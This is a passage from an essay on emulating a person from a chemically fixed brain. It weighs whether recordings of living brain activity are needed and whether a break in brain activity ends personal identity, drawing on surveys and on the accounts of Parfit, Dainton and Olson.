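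None of this guarantees that a model started from a guess will settle into normal activity. If the guess is bad or the parameters are slightly off, the model might fall silent or enter something like a seizure. Patients who recover offer only limited reassurance, because a living brain has regulatory mechanisms that a model might lack.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 model that researchers at UC Berkeley built from the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. They had no record of what that fly's brain was doing when it died. When they sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread, the resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. So a model can reproduce some recognisable activity without the original state. The result is modest, because the researchers silenced most of the virtual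 brain to keep it from interfering, and feeding is an instinct that doesn't depend on what one fly has learned. Schons, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, calls the model "still far from a complete, virtual fly".

### Recordings from the living brain

Many neuroscientists think activity data would help. In a survey run between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked them what one might need, beyond a static snapshot of a brain, to read a memory from it. Respondents could pick several answers. The most popular was measurements of changing neuronal activity (46.5%), followed by information about the animal's experiences and mental states (43.0%).

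That second figure suggests that many respondents were thinking about how to interpret a brain. Knowing what an animal has experienced doesn't restore anything that fixation destroyed, but it could help a researcher match patterns of synapses to events. Only 15.2% chose measurements of chemical and electrical gradients, which are among the things fixation most clearly destroys. More would probably have chosen them if respondents had mainly been worried about the brain's state at the moment of preservation.

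The survey's respondents gave a median estimate of 40% for a successful emulation, assuming modellers would have activity recordings from other members of the species. The median rose to 62% when the question specified recordings from the same animal.

Recordings may not explain the whole rise. The 40% question described a detailed map like one aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation might provide, while the 62% question described a complete map at or below the "critical scale", the level of detail at which the brain stores memories. Respondents who doubted that preservation keeps enough detail could have raised their estimates just because the second map was complete.

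A median also doesn't show how divided people were. On the related question of whether a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, answers clustered near 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among specialists in the physical traces of memory and 50% among the other group, who had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

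The results also call for caution because only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of those who began the survey didn't finish it. But the invitation described it only as a survey on the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people joined because of strong feelings about brain preservation.

The researchers have strong ties to the subject. McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, Kendziorra runs the preservation company Tomorrow Biostasis, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. CryoDAO, an association that funds cryopreservation research, supported the work with a grant. These interests could have influenced how the researchers worded the questions, in which they told respondents to assume that preservation had gone perfectly. But the same interests make the researchers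 less likely to have exaggerated the need for recordings, a finding that is awkward for anyone selling preservation.

A prize could test this view more directly than a survey. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 for decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections, according to *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired. A convincing winning entry would show that at least one kind of memory can be read without activity measurements from the same brain.

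An emulation could need recordings of the brain's activity without needing the brain's state at the moment of scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two uses for recordings made before preservation. Modellers fit the model's parameters to some of the recordings, then compare its activity with the rest to check whether it behaves like the original brain.

Observing a brain's activity may not be enough to fit an emulation to it, because different circuits can produce the same activity. If two neurons always fire together, for example, either one might be driving the other, or a third neuron might be driving both. To find out, an experimenter has to make one of them fire and see whether the other follows. Researchers can do this with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such experiments to be essential for accurate emulation.

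A recording made a month before the scan would serve either purpose about as well as one made on the last day, provided the brain hadn't changed much in between, even though it would reveal nothing about what the person was thinking when the activity stopped. A perfect record of the brain's final millisecond would supply the starting state x(0) but very little about the rules f, because it would show each neuron in only one condition and not how it responds to others. The 62% figure is therefore a reason to study a brain while it is alive, but it doesn't show that a fixed brain is useless without its last state.

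The need for recordings could still be the more serious obstacle to emulating people. Single-neuron recordings in humans come from patients in clinical settings and cover tiny volumes of tissue. If modellers don't learn from work on small animals how to infer function from structure, the people hardest to emulate will be those whose brain activity wasn't recorded before preservation, because it can't be recorded afterwards.

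## Whether a break in brain activity ends the person

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where the participants set aside questions of identity to concentrate on the brain. Yet in their remark about coma and near-drowning, they treat identity as returning along with function. Doctors can check whether function has returned by testing whether a patient can speak, reason and remember, but they have no further test for identity. When they see the same body, memories and manner, they take it for granted that this is the same person.

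Hardly anyone would disagree, but people could agree for different reasons. The patient has the same memories and character, the same brain and the same living body as before, and any of these might be what makes them the same person. An emulation would have only the memories and character. The roadmap's remark therefore supports emulation only if those are enough to make someone the same person, which Sandberg and Bostrom don't argue.

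"The same" is also ambiguous. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a white ball painted red is still one and the same ball. An accurate emulation would be very like the original person, but the dispute is about whether it would be that person.

### Three accounts of survival

Parfit extends John Locke's idea that memory makes someone the same person over time. Memory alone can't be enough, because people forget things they did, so Parfit also counts other links, such as intentions that a person later carries out, and beliefs, desires and traits that persist. Two days in a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many links as successive days do in nearly everyone's life. An adult may have few direct links to their childhood, but a chain of strongly connected days joins the two.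 Parfit calls such a chain psychological continuity.

On the view he builds from this, a later person is you if they are psychologically continuous with you, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with you in the same way. A surgical patient easily meets these conditions, since their memories and character survive in their own brain through the break in activity. Whether an emulation meets them depends on which causes count. It fails if only the normal cause counts, because that includes the brain's continued existence. If any reliable cause counts, it passes, provided that the scan and model reliably reproduce the person's psychology. That causal link to the original would be missing wherever a modeller had to fill in a typical value from other people's brains.

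Parfit thinks we needn't choose between these versions. If an artificial eye gave a blind person normal visual experiences, that would be just as good as seeing, even if someone refused to call it seeing. He argues that psychological continuity with an unusual cause is likewise about as good as ordinary survival, whatever we call it.

Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, think experience matters more to a person's survival than memory or character. It is hard to imagine your present stream of experience continuing without you, even if you lost your memories. But if survival required actual experience, no one would survive dreamless sleep. Dainton (2015), in *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, therefore identifies each of us with a capacity for consciousness, which can go unused but must never lapse. He compares it to the live rail of an electric railway,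 which can carry a continuous voltage whether it is one long piece of metal or several short ones laid end to end.

A brain at 18 °C may no longer have this capacity, because no ordinary stimulus would wake the patient. Dainton and Bayne allow for a brain that has lost the capacity but will regain it if left to itself in normal conditions. A cold patient with no circulation would die if left alone, unless the heart-lung machine counts as part of the normal conditions. Dainton has also considered a looser version, on which a person survives as long as fairly minor alterations would restore consciousness. Warming an intact brain plausibly counts as minor, so the patient survives on this version, though Dainton concedes that it leaves many borderline cases. A fixed brain isn't a borderline case, because nobody can undo the chemical bonds formed by fixation. Its capacity has gone, and a later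 emulation would have a new one even if it were conscious.

Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, explains that animalists deny we are fundamentally persons. An animal could lose its memories, or even its consciousness, and still exist. Parfit later suggested that we are the parts of human beings that think, but Olson (2015) argues that this conflicts with every account based on psychological continuity, including Parfit's own.

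For an animalist, a break in brain activity matters only if it kills the animal. A patient at 18 °C still has a slow metabolism, so there is a good case that they are still alive. An animal may even survive a complete stop in metabolism. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, note that researchers have preserved and revived nematode worms, and most people would say that the same worms came back. But as far as anyone knows, fixation kills the animal permanently, and an emulation is not an animal.

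### The argument from surgical patients

The roadmap's remark about near-drowning suggests an argument that surgery makes clearer:

1. If survival required unbroken brain activity, patients whose brains fall silent during surgery would not survive their operations.
2. They do survive.
3. So survival does not require unbroken brain activity.

Ordinary sleep couldn't support this argument, because a sleeping brain is electrically active. A few neurons may still fire under a flat EEG, although the coldest patients had hardly any spikes left. Someone might reject the first step because of this remaining activity, but they would then have to believe that scattered spikes keep a person in existence, which is much less appealing than the idea that an ongoing pattern of activity does.

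The second step rests on something nearly everyone believes but no medical test could confirm. Someone could still insist that the original patient died on the table and a new person woke up with the old memories. Asking the patient wouldn't help, because a new person would also remember arriving at the hospital. As Parfit writes of a different case, "who someone is cannot be shown by who he thinks he is". The best reason to accept the second step is that denying it would mean concluding that surgeons kill these patients and families take strangers home. It is more reasonable to reject the theory that a person survives only if brain activity never stops.

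The patient could be the same person after the break in brain activity even if they did not exist during it. Parfit imagines that his gold watch once lay in pieces for a month on a repairer's shelf. Whether the watch existed in pieces or stopped existing and then began again, he got the same watch back.

Kenneth Hayworth, whose group offers the memory-decoding prize, tries to take the argument further in *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010). He tells a story about a man with an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a brain artery. Surgeons offer to cool him to 10 °C and stop his brain activity for an hour while they repair it. He refuses because he thinks this would end him, and the aneurysm kills him. Hayworth believes that people who reject brain preservation make the same mistake. He proposes starting an emulation in roughly the state of a patient waking from such an operation. He expects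 that once a few emulations have succeeded, it will seem silly to ask whether an emulation is really the same person.

The surgical cases count against the claim that survival requires continuous brain activity, but they don't establish what is enough for survival. The patient keeps a living brain that can resume its activity, which a fixed brain can't do. Someone who agrees with Dainton or Olson can therefore accept all three steps and still deny that the emulation is the person. An emulation's satisfaction with its survival wouldn't settle the matter either, because its reports would be evidence only of how accurate the emulation was. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about its survival, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn what it was.

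People who think a break in brain activity ends the person have no reason to ask for a scan that captures that activity. If a person's capacity for consciousness ended at fixation, giving the model every voltage from the last millisecond would not restore it, because a record of activity doesn't continue the activity. People who hold this view need a method that avoids the break, such as Moravec's gradual replacement.

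### New material and multiple copies

Besides a break in activity, emulation from a fixed brain involves moving the person to a different material, and there could be several copies of them. People may find these two changes more troubling than the break. Other procedures, real and imagined, combine these three features differently.

| Procedure | Does the original brain's activity stop? | New material? | Could there be several copies? |
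| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery under deep cooling | Yes | No | No |
| Vitrifying a brain without fixative and reviving it | Yes | No | No |
| Gradual replacement with artificial parts | No | Yes | Yes, once the result is software |
| Emulation from a scan of a living brain | No | Yes | Yes, and the original person remains |
| Emulation from a fixed brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surgical patients provide evidence only about the break in activity, not about replacing the brain's material. Dainton argues that a person could survive even very rapid replacement of their neurons with exact duplicates, as long as the potential for continuous consciousness never lapsed. If artificial parts could also support consciousness, someone who wouldn't survive fixation might survive gradual replacement. Animalists would probably disagree, since no animal would be left by the end of the replacement.

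If two emulations of the same brain were each the original person, they would have to be the same person as each other, yet one could be in pain while the other felt nothing. Parfit's account of identity therefore rules out branching, in which one person continues as two. In his best-known example, a teletransporter on Earth records the exact state of every cell in his body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica from new matter. In a later version, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live while his replica has forty years. Parfit accepts that he and the replica are two people, but denies that his situation is nearly as bad as ordinary death, and describes such a prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival" (Parfit 1987).

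Hayworth accepts multiple copies too. He imagines telling a man called John that a machine will copy him and that a researcher will then stick a pin in one of the two Johns. Before the copying, John sees no reason to care which. Once he has been copied, the John about to feel the pin is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth concludes that our feelings about the self are illogical, because no physical difference justifies the change. But the two Johns now have separate bodies and experiences, and only one will feel the pin. If continuity of experience matters, this is a good reason for the two Johns to feel differently.

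In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) argues that the brain's electrical noise may be "wildly" random, with extreme jumps much more common than a bell curve predicts and effects that recur unpredictably long afterwards. Shores worries that an emulation with such noise would drift away from the original and might become an entirely different person. This is a fair warning to modellers, since the wrong kind of noise could distort someone's character. But noise in your own brain could have led you to act differently this morning, and you would still be the same person. Such noise, like chaos, is therefore no reason to capture the brain's last state.

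Surveys suggest that people disagree about emulation even when they assume it works perfectly. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 people involved in preserving bodies and brains. Sixteen believed, or leaned towards believing, that an ideal emulation of themselves would be genuine revival, five rejected the idea or leaned against it, and one was unsure. The researchers acknowledge that people in this field are likely to be optimistic about it, which makes the five doubters more notable. They also cite a survey of philosophers in which 40.1% thought the teletransporter would kill its user and 35.2% thought the user would survive.

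Neither set of figures shows how many people objected to the break rather than to the new material or the possibility of copies. But Parfit's teletransporter records the exact state of every cell, including everything fixation would lose. If the philosophers had a similar machine in mind, many would presumably still have doubts about an emulation that started from the brain's last state.

### The missing minutes

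An emulation made from a fixed brain would probably not remember the last moments before fixation, and perhaps not the last several minutes. People often lose memories of short periods like this and are still considered the same person. Sedated patients may talk to their doctors and remember nothing afterwards, and a blow to the head can erase memory of the moments before it.

Parfit took sleeping pills that had a similar effect. He would stay awake for an hour after taking one, but the next morning he would remember nothing of the second half. He says that during that half-hour he was not psychologically continuous with the man who would wake up, and that his relation to that man was in some respects like a relation to another person.

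By Parfit's own definition, the break seems smaller than this. His links to the next morning include beliefs, desires and traits as well as memories, and when he woke he still had nearly all of them, except what was new in that half-hour. The same would be true of someone in the last minutes before a scan. On Parfit's account, losing those minutes is a real but small loss that doesn't threaten identity. On Locke's simple view it would threaten identity, since the emulation couldn't remember what the person did in those minutes, but so would forgetting any morning of one's life.

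Amnesia doesn't threaten identity on Dainton's account, which ties identity to the capacity for consciousness, or on Olson's, which ties it to the animal. Both the capacity and the animal continue through sedation and concussion, whatever the person forgets. These accounts count against the emulation being the same person, but for reasons that would apply even if it remembered everything up to the last second.

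Hayworth distinguishes a person's momentary point of view from the memories, skills and habits built up over a lifetime, and argues that the activity of a single moment contains very little that is distinctive. He says his own experience of happiness is more like his friend John's than like his own experience of sadness. This is a good reason to think that losing the last moment's activity would remove little of what sets a person apart, but a weaker reason to think that identity consists of those memories, skills and habits. Hayworth describes Clive Wearing, whose brain damage took away his memories of his past and his ability to form new ones. Most people would say that Wearing survived, which is easier to explain if his continuing consciousness or his living body matters too. Hayworth accepts that how much weight to give the momentary point of view and how much to give the lifetime store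 is partly a matter of personal preference.

A modeller might use a video of the person's last minutes to fill the gap in the emulation's memory, but the apparent memory would then come from the video rather than from the person's experience. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a climber is knocked out in a fall and later hears from a companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember the shout, but the apparent memory comes from the companion's later account.

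A letter would avoid this confusion. If Parfit made a decision after taking one of his pills, he had to write it down for the morning, and he once found such a letter under his razor. Someone awaiting a scan could do the same, and would need to if they changed their mind at the last minute about whether anyone should run the emulation.
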